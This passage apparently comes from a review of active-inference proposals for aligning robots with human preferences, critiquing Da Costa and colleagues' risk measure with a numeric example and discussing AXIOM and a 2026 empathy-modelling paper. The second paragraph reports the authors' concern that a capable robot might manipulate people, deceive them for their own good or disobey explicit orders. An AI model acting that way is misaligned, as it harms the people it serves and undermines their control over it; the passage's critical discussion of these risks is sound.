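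Da Costa and colleagues argue that this makes the robot cautious, since it avoids outcomes that its preferences make improbable. But matching a distribution has the same odd effect here as it had on the robot that preferred red lamps. Suppose the preferred distribution gives low harm 0.95 and serious harm 0.05, and the robot can always see how the person is. An action with an even chance of serious harm has a risk of 0.83, so the robot avoids it. But an action that is certain to avoid serious harm has a risk of 0.05, while one with a 5 per cent chance of serious harm has a risk of 0, so the robot prefers the 5 per cent chance. As with the lamps, a sharper preference would shrink this effect but not remove it.

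They acknowledge other difficulties. A robot that understood people well could use that understanding to manipulate them, and even a benevolent one might deceive people for their own good or disobey their explicit orders. They suggest limiting what such robots can do until they understand people well enough. The robot would also look only as far ahead as it thinks the person does, so it would be poorly suited to protecting someone from dangers they can't foresee. They leave the question of how to weigh harm to different people as an ethical and social one.

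This part of the proposal is entirely conceptual. It needs agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own, and Da Costa and colleagues say nobody has yet developed such agents. The program AXIOM does implement their ideas about learning the structure of a world, and it masters arcade games within 10,000 steps. Performance in an arcade game can show that a program has learned how objects move, but not whether it can learn what a person wants.

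*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) implements agents that infer others' preferences as hidden variables. How much an agent cares about those preferences is a separate number, $\lambda$, which the researchers set because it doesn't arise from the agent's own needs. With $\lambda$ at zero, an agent could presumably still infer what someone wanted but would give it no weight.
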